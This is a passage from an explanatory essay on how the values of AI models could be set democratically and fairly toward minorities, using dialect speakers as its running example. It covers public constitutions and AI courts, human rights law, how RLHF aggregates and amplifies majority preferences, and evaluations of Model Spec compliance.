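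In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that Anthropic's method of training on written principles makes a model's values easier to inspect, but leaves individual decisions opaque and lacks democratic legitimacy. Abiri proposes a more public arrangement in which citizens would deliberate on a constitution for AI and "AI courts" would apply its principles to concrete cases. Developers would then train models on the resulting case law.

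The courts are the more useful half of this proposal for minorities. A dialect speaker could bring a case instead of looking for 286 new allies, and the court would have to give reasons. But public authorship does not protect a minority from the majority that writes the constitution. If 785 of the thousand participants write the standard language into it, a court that applies it faithfully will rule against the dialect speakers.

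International human rights law offers a standard that neither the voters nor the company wrote. According to Caputo, many principles in Anthropic's earlier constitution drew on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, now applies this standard to language models. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that models that refuse to criticize governments may be spreading restrictions that particular governments want. Human rights law protects political criticism even if a local majority objects to it.

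This body of law protects some minorities better than others. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects linguistic minorities' use of their own language. But the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages excludes dialects of a country's official language, so it might not protect the people in the running example.

The most defensible arrangement would probably use human rights law as the minimum and let affected groups propose additions before anyone knows how the vote will go. Removing a right would take a much higher threshold than adding one. A panel not chosen solely by the developer would settle disputes and publish its reasons. The list of protected rights should stay short, because each one takes a question away from the public, including minorities who might want a different answer.

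### How preference training turns many opinions into one ranking

Training can fail to make a model follow a rule that has passed the vote, the review and the courts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the main model to produce high-scoring ones. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that RLHF settles disagreement between raters only implicitly.

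In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that this process works much like a Borda count when raters' preferences conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Training adjusts the scores until each response's predicted share of wins, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual share. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted share, so a response with a higher score must have won a larger share of its comparisons. That share is its Borda score.

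*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colors, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two. So training would favor red, although three of the five people like blue best.

Here the minority's favorite, red, wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda tends to favor responses that few people strongly object to, which can suit minorities but can also make answers bland. Red wins, though, only because green is on the list. Everyone ranks green directly below red, like a slightly worse copy, and without green, blue wins three to two. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions of each answer the model wrote.

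Many developers also replace the raters' split verdict on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Blue then beats both other colors outright and gets the top score. If 70% of raters prefer a standard-language answer and 30% prefer a dialect one, the training data record only that the standard-language answer won.

### How 70% becomes nearly 100%

The next stage of training exaggerates whatever majority the scores contain. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how often a fully trained model gives each of two answers. The frequency is proportional to:

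(how often the starting model gives the answer) × (share of people who prefer it)^(1/β)

The setting β controls how closely the new model must stay to the starting model. Developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises people's preferences to a power between 10 and 100. The table's figures apply to a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

| People who prefer the standard language | Standard-language answers at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
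|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 99.98% | Practically all |
| 80% | 99.9999% | Practically all |

The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose it answers in dialect only 1% of the time, and 60% of people want dialect. At β = 0.1, the trained model would still use dialect only about 37% of the time, while at β = 0.01 it would use it practically always. The choice of β, a technical setting most voters won't have heard of, can therefore determine whether the majority gets its way.

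These figures describe a theoretical optimum, which real training only approaches. Slocum and colleagues propose a method with a separate setting for variety. At one value of this setting, the model's answers match the population's preferences exactly. In tests on a small model, the method produced more varied text than ordinary training, with less loss of quality than making the output more random. It worked best at settings well short of an exact match.

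Proportional answers would suit a question about politics, where a user may want to see several views. They would be useless for choosing the reply language, because every user, dialect speaker or not, would get an answer in dialect at random 30% of the time. The model has to choose the language based on who is asking, or at least on the language they write in.

### Attempts to measure the loss

Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much satisfaction the average user can lose as a result. It divides the highest average satisfaction any model could achieve by the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. Some loss is unavoidable, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to how consistently people choose the answer they like better. With RLHF, it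 can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on how developers select the pairs. Nash learning, which optimizes against the comparisons directly, achieves the best possible guarantee. These results are worst cases for the average user, so they don't measure how much a particular minority loses in practice.

People with strong preferences may lose the most. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that RLHF, in effect, gives less weight to people who strongly favor one of the outputs, because a very strong preference barely changes the data. Somebody who picks dialect 99 times out of 100 looks almost the same as somebody who picks it 95 times, even if dialect matters far more to the first person. Storable votes give strong preferences more weight by letting people cast more votes on the issues they care about.

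Experiments suggest that keeping disagreement in the training data can change how a model behaves. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority verdicts, perhaps partly because keeping every rating left about three times as much training data. The prompts all concerned gender, and less toxic output does not necessarily mean that the minority is satisfied.

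The choice of raters also matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) selected 145 raters from an existing dataset to match US adults on seven traits, including age, ethnicity and religion. They trained some models on this panel's choices and others on the choices of all the raters in the dataset, then judged the models against the 75 principles from the 2023 experiment. The panel's models came first under all six ranking methods. This is one of the few tests of whether training moves a model toward a text written by the public, though the models were small.

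Even so, a group that makes up 1% of the population would get only one or two of the 145 seats. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses the view that minorities should have some influence even if their numbers would not entitle them to it. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on everyone's data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and trains a copy further on the minority's data. The copy represents the minority better, but the developer has to know who belongs to the minority and decide when to use each model.

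The simplest safeguard for dialect speakers may be to keep raters' language preferences out of the pooled data. If the adopted rule says to answer in the language the user writes in, raters who understand the dialect should judge whether a response follows that rule.

### Whether the model follows the text

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's first full set of tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. The tests use 596 short prompts covering 225 specific points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant.

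| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, although the older models were trained before some of the rules existed. GPT-5 Thinking came first, but it also graded the test, which may have favored its own answers. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

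The published results give scores by model and by section of the document, but not by user group. A group could fare very badly with little effect on the model's total score. If 12 of the 596 prompts were in dialect and a model failed every one, its score would be at most two points lower than if it had passed them all, which is no more than the gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Other tests come closer to the question but don't answer it. The 2023 experiment's bias results concern stereotypes about groups, not how well a model follows its rules when members of those groups use it. In 2024, OpenAI researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to identical requests from users with different names and found that harmful stereotypes rarely explained the differences. That study did not measure compliance with a specification, but it showed that a developer can test for unequal treatment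 without knowing who its users are.

To test compliance for dialect speakers, the developer could write each prompt in both the standard language and the dialect, then compare how often the model follows the rules. If the true rates were 87% for the standard language and 77% for the dialect, about 230 prompts in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Dialect speakers would have to help write the prompts and check the grades, because an automated grader that misinterprets the dialect could pass an answer that speakers would reject.
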